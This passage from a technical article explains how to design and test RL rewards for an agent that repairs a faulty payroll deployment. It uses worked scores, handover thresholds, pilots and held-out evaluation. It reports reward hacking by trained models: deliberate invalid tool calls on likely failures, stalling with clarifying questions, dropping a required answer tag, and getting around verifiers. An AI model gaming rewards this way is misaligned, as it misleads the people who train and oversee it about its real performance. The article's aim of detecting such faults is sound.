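- 1 if the payroll service runs release 4.1, the cause field names release 4.2 and nothing else has changed;
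- −1 for any wrong or unrequested change;
- 0.2 for handing over without having changed anything;
- 0 otherwise.

The comparison leaves out the note, the handover itself and anything that a rollback always changes, such as the deployment log.

| Run | Activity reward | State reward |
|---|---|---|
| Long note of film trivia, no queries | 0.2 + 0.2 + 0 + 0 = 0.40 | 0 |
| Three queries, long note (overlap 0.3), no fix | 0.2 + 0.2 + 0.09 + 0.3 = 0.79 | 0 |
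| Two queries, correct fix, short note (overlap 0.2) | 0.2 + 0 + 0.06 + 0.2 = 0.46 | 1 |
| The same, with a duplicate ticket | 0.2 + 0 + 0.06 + 0.2 = 0.46 | −1 |
| Two queries, honest handover, short note (overlap 0.1) | 0.2 + 0 + 0.03 + 0.2 = 0.43 | 0.2 |

If these five runs formed one GRPO group, the activity reward would give an advantage of +1.98 to the run with three queries and no fix, and −0.34 to the correct fix. The state reward would give +1.51 to the correct fix, +0.25 to the handover and −1.63 to the duplicate ticket. Repairing the service adds nothing to the activity reward, so changing that reward's weights would not make it reward the repair.

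A bonus for setting the ticket to "resolved" would only bring back false closures. In *How to Stop Shipping Low-Quality RL Environments (with Examples)*, Wright (2026) lists them among the faults she sees repeatedly in training environments.

The AWS guide *Creating assets for multi-turn reinforcement learning* recommends scoring the final result first and adding other rewards sparingly. It also recommends deciding in advance how to score timeouts, malformed answers and empty ones. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that their company, Cursor, created a loophole by initially discarding training examples with an invalid tool call. Its coding model learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. The state reward scores a run with an invalid call by the state it leaves behind, like any other run.

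### When handing over pays

The handover threshold worked out for the invoice ticket can be written for any loss. Let *p* be the chance that an attempted repair succeeds, *L* the average loss when it fails, and *E* the reward for handing over. An attempt earns *p* − (1 − *p*)*L* on average, so it pays better than a handover when

p > (E + L) / (1 + L)

With *E* = 0.2 and *L* = 1, the threshold is 1.2/2, or 60%. This assumes that every failed attempt leaves a wrong change behind. If only half of them do and the rest earn 0, *L* falls to 0.5 and the threshold to 47%.

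Raising *E* to 0.5 moves the threshold to 75%, and raising it to 0.9 moves it to 95%. With *E* at 0.9, an agent that could repair 90% of incidents would average 0.8 by attempting them and 0.9 by handing them over, so it would learn in training to hand over all of them.

Whether that is a mistake depends on the company's costs. If a handover costs *H* and a wrong change costs *B*, attempting is cheaper when *p* is above 1 − *H*/*B*. A threshold of 60% therefore suits a company for which a wrong change costs 2.5 times as much as a handover. If a wrong change costs 20 times as much, the threshold should be 95% and the reward 0.9.

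Even a sensible threshold can cause problems early in training. Suppose the untrained agent repairs 30% of incidents and damages something in the rest. Its attempts average −0.4, so training pushes it towards handing incidents over before it has learned to repair more of them. Once every run in a group hands over, the training signal disappears.

For a newsletter from the research institute Epoch AI, Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI laboratories and suppliers of training environments. Several wanted a model to pass a task at least 2 or 3% of the time before being trained on it. That rate can be enough when success earns 1 and everything else earns 0, but under the reward used here, an agent with a 3% success rate would average −0.94 per attempt. Engineers could start with *E* = 0 and *L* = 0.1, which puts the threshold at 9%, and raise both as the agent improves. They would have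 to test that schedule, because its early stages barely discourage careless changes.

Part of the reward for Cursor's model depended on the edits it made. Because unwritten code was never penalized, the model learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, which is a kind of handover. Jackson and colleagues write that editing rates fall steeply if nobody intervenes. They noticed the change through monitoring and altered the reward, but they don't publish the original or revised formula.

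### Known runs before training

Engineers first score runs with known outcomes, as they did for the invoice ticket. The reference repair should earn 1, and an agent that does nothing should earn 0. Running the idle agent right after a reference repair is a useful check on the reset between runs. If the reset is incomplete, the service may still be on release 4.1 with the cause filled in, and the idle agent will earn 1. Wright names incomplete resets and outdated data as common faults.

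Terminal-Bench 3 shows why the reference repair needs testing too. *What Makes a Terminal-Bench Task Hard?* (Lue Chee Lip, Moraski and colleagues, 2026) examined 125 tasks that no agent had passed honestly.

| Finding | Tasks |
|---|---|
| The reference solution failed | 14 |
| Technical faults caused at least half of the failures | 8 |
| Agents could pass only by getting around the verifier | 4 |
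| Too little evidence to tell | 21 |
| Apparently sound but unsolved | 78 |

Anyone who saw only the agents' scores would have blamed the agents for all 125. Even the 78 are uncertain, because the record has only one run of the reference solution for 53 of them.

An idle run can also expose a fault in a published example. The sample reward function in AWS's guide gives 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong answer in the right format, and −0.1 for an answer in the wrong format. It also gives 0 to a run in which the model writes no message, so writing nothing scores higher than answering in the wrong format.

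The fixed-answer run for the payroll incident rolls back whichever service the company updated last, names that release as the cause and reads no logs. It earns 1 because the latest release did cause this incident. The training set therefore also needs incidents with other causes, such as a disk that fills up on the day of a release. If *q* is the share of incidents caused by the latest release, and a needless rollback earns −1, then always rolling back earns 2*q* − 1 on average. Handing the incident over earns 0.2, which is more only if *q* is below 60%.

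Partial credit raises the score of an agent that always gives the same answer. *Bug Triage Reward & Grader Design*, from a hackathon project, describes a reward that gives an agent 1, 0.67, 0.33 or 0 points for a bug's priority, depending on how many levels off its answer is. If the four levels were equally common, an agent that always picked the second-highest would average 0.67 without reading any reports.

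The irrelevant-answer run submits film trivia and repairs nothing, so it correctly earns 0 under the state reward. On benchmarks that also check for particular text, the irrelevant answer should be as long as possible. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* found that an agent that outputs all the data passes 40% of τ-bench's airline tasks and 9.6% of its retail tasks, slightly more than an idle agent.

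The next tests are edited versions of the correct run, as in mutation testing. In these, the agent rolls back to release 4.0, also rolls back a neighbouring service, names the wrong release or opens a second ticket. Each edited run should earn −1. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) applies this kind of test to τ-bench's scorer by replaying recorded runs, which requires no model calls. A recorded pass scored 1, and corrupting one database write or one required answer reduced the score to 0. But this scorer also passes some idle runs, as described earlier, so an idle test is still needed even when the edited runs fail as they should.

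Finally, engineers score and read real attempts by the untrained model. AWS's *Best practices for multi-turn reinforcement learning in Amazon SageMaker AI*, a blog post about the company's own training service, advises simplifying the task if the untrained model never succeeds.

### A pilot

A pilot is a short training run to see what behavior the reward produces. AWS's *Hyperparameters reference* suggests 50 steps for a first screening and says 32 prompts per step are enough. With the default of eight runs per prompt, that makes 12,800 runs. These must happen in an isolated copy of the company's systems, because an agent that learns by trial and error will delete records and trigger workflows.

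AWS's examples come from *SOP-Bench* (Nandi, Datta and colleagues, 2025), which tests whether agents can follow a company's written procedures. A language model wrote the procedures, data and tools, and people checked them. The first version contained more than 1,800 tasks in ten industries. Its customer service tasks have ten simulated tools that return recorded responses for given inputs.

Recorded responses suit agents that only look things up. In the payroll incident, the tool would keep returning the recorded error after the rollback, so the agent couldn't tell that its repair had worked. For tools that change something, AWS recommends a copy that keeps changes during the run and discards them all afterward.

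The average reward is a poor guide during the pilot. In this invented comparison, the last two agents both average 0.58 under the state reward.

| Agent | Repaired | Wrong change | Handed over | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hands over everything | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0.20 |
| Careful | 55% | 5% | 40% | 0.58 |
| Reckless | 79% | 21% | 0% | 0.58 |

A company that has set *E* and *L* to match its costs should be indifferent between the careful agent and the reckless one. If it prefers one, the table shows that it has set *E* or *L* incorrectly.

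Simple alarms on the reward can miss such differences. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, flag a short trial run if the average reward is above 0.5 while the success rate is below 20%. Under the activity reward, this rule would catch an agent that earns 0.79 by making three queries and repairing nothing, but miss one that earns 0.40 by writing film trivia. Under the state reward, it would miss the agent that hands over everything. The rule comes from grid worlds with small networks, where it sometimes raised false alarms.

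It is safer to plot a separate curve for each check: the release, the cause, the other records and the handovers. AWS's *Custom reward functions for multi-turn reinforcement learning with Amazon Nova Forge* (2026) describes a training run in which a model received a vague programming request and could ask a simulated user for details. The reward added up to 1.0 for correct code and 0.6 for asking first, and subtracted 0.4 for writing code without asking. The share of runs in which the model asked a question rose from roughly 34% to 96%, but the code hardly improved. The program that scored correctness had returned the same value for every run, so the component with the largest weight had no effect on training, and none of the overall curves showed this.

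AWS's remedy is to track the spread of each component within groups. The post doesn't mention another weakness in the weights. Correct code without a question scored 1.0 − 0.4 = 0.6, the same as useless code after a question on the first turn.

Counts of actions can also reveal a problem. In the student report *Reward Density and Process-Reward Hacking in a Code-Repair MDP*, Wheeler and Lofwall trained a small network to choose a code-repair system's next action. When rewarded for intermediate steps, the network solved none of the held-out problems in any of five training runs. Running tests made up 31% of its actions, compared with 8% under a reward that took costs into account, and its average repair attempt was nearly three times as long. The activity reward encourages the same behaviour by giving credit for diagnostic calls, though its limit of three credited calls would contain the effect.

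Engineers should also read transcripts of the highest-scoring runs. These all score exactly 1 under the state reward, so it makes sense to start with the shortest runs and those with commands that the reference repair doesn't use. *HealthAgentBench* (2026), a set of healthcare tasks, read transcripts from several agents before accepting each task, and redesigned tasks where an agent had found a shortcut, such as an evaluation script it could access, or where more than one answer was reasonable.

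A reward can be flawed even if a pilot run finds no problems. AWS reports that most failures in its runs became identifiable within roughly 30 steps. But in the CHERRL experiments on biased judges, the earliest of the six shortcuts took hold at step 68, so a 50-step pilot would have missed all six.

### Held-out incidents and a separate measure

Testing the agent on held-out incidents, which it never trained on, shows whether what it learned applies beyond the training set. But if the same reward function scores the agent's work on those incidents, the test can't show whether the reward is right. For example, an agent that writes film trivia earns 0.40 under the activity reward on new incidents too.

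AWS's best-practices post therefore recommends building a separate evaluation before writing the reward. For SOP-Bench, the evaluation gives 1 if every field of the final answer is correct and 0 otherwise, while the reward gives partial credit for each correct field. An answer with five of six fields right scores 0.83 in training and 0 in the evaluation.

In one AWS run, the evaluation exposed a fault in the reward. The benchmark reads only answers inside a particular tag, but the reward also accepted answers inside a different tag. The model learned to leave out the required tag, so its reward rose while its benchmark score fell.

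In a second case, an aircraft inspection task, the reward stalled at about 3.7 out of 5, and the trained model did worse on the benchmark than the untrained one. Transcripts showed that the example in the instructions omitted a field the answer needed and used the wrong tag. AWS corrected the example and dropped the unanswerable field, and reports that task success then rose 13 percent for a 20-billion-parameter model. It doesn't give the starting rate or say whether it means percentage points. If the evaluation also dropped the field, an exact match became easier, so the comparison is fair only if both models were scored on the revised test.

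When the same function computes the training and validation rewards, a rising training reward with a flat validation reward points to overfitting, not reward hacking as the post's table of symptoms says. A trick that works on every incident would raise both rewards. The post warns elsewhere that its evaluation service uses the agent's own reward function, and that only an independent scorer can catch a faulty reward function. In the bug-triage project, the evaluation score is the training reward on a different scale, so the two always match once rescaled.

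SOP-Bench's exact match also wouldn't be enough for the payroll incident, because it checks only the final answer, not what the agent did to the system. A better measure would be the held-out check described for the invoice ticket, with an hour of traffic instead of a few minutes. This check is too slow for thousands of training runs but feasible for a few hundred held-out ones.

AWS's *Model evaluation* advises using the same held-out set throughout and including prompts that caused earlier failures. It reports both the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds and the chance that all of them do. For an incident that the agent repairs 60% of the time, these are 99.9% and 1.7% at *k* = 8. A company gets one attempt at a live incident, so the first figure is of little use. The documentation also defines a successful run in two ways, as one that reaches a set threshold or as one that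 earns any positive reward, and the second definition would count every handover as a success.

### When to stop

Engineers should write the stopping rule before training, when they have no attractive curve to defend. For this incident, they could check 200 validation incidents every ten steps, AWS's default interval, and stop if any of these happens:

- success on the separate measure hasn't improved for three checks;
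- wrong changes exceed the rate the company accepts;
- the agent hands over more incidents than it did before training, without making fewer wrong changes.

They then keep the version that scores best on the separate check, not the one with the highest reward. At a success rate of 60%, a check on 200 incidents has a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points, so a single small drop may be chance. Rare damage is harder to rule out, because an agent that makes no wrong changes in 200 runs could still make one in about 1.5% of runs.

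Choosing the best of ten checks also favours one that scored well by chance. AWS recommends splitting the data into training, validation and test sets. Engineers should not use the test incidents until they have chosen a version.

### What the reward still misses

An agent that repairs the payroll service but attaches an irrelevant note still receives a reward of 1. A small bonus for a useful note, given only after a correct repair, would discourage this, but it would again require a judge, with its biases, to assess the note.

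The four scores are also crude. A duplicate ticket gets the same penalty as a deleted database, and an agent that has made one wrong change it can't reverse loses nothing more by making another. It also gains nothing by admitting the mistake, since a handover earns 0.2 only if nothing has changed. Scoring a wrong change followed by an accurate handover at −0.5 would reward honesty, but it would also reduce the penalty for careless attempts. If every failure scored −0.5, the threshold for attempting a repair would fall from 60% to 47%.

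A handover earns the same reward after careful investigation as it does on the first step, so the reward gives the agent no incentive to save the next engineer any work, and the agent may never gather the evidence that its chance of success was above 60%. The state reward also misses changes that the agent made and reversed, private data that it read unnecessarily, and damage that appears only later. For example, if release 4.2 changed the payroll record format, release 4.1 might run normally until the end of the month and then calculate the wrong salaries.

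### What the design costs

According to Barber and Denain's interviews, a training task usually costs between $200 and $2,000. At those prices, 200 incidents would cost $40,000 to $400,000. A realistic copy of a complex workplace product can add around $300,000, although simpler website copies cost about $20,000. Testing adds agent costs, which Lue Chee Lip and colleagues logged at $105,933 for 639 scored tasks, or about $166 each.

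Estimates of computing costs vary widely. Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* assumes 500,000 tokens per run at $15 per million, or $7.50 per run. If each task is used five times, with 64 runs each time, computing costs $2,400 per task. At the same price per run, the 12,800-run pilot would cost $96,000. Mechanize sells training environments, so it benefits if customers think cheap tasks are a false economy.

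By contrast, training an email-search assistant with a 14-billion-parameter model took about $80 of GPU time and one week of engineering, according to Corbitt's *How to Train Your Agent*. The payroll agent's costs would depend mainly on its model and the length of its runs, and a few dozen trial runs would show that length before anyone commits to a pilot.

Reading 30 transcripts at ten minutes each takes five hours, so doing this at each of the ten checks in a 100-step training run would take 50 hours.
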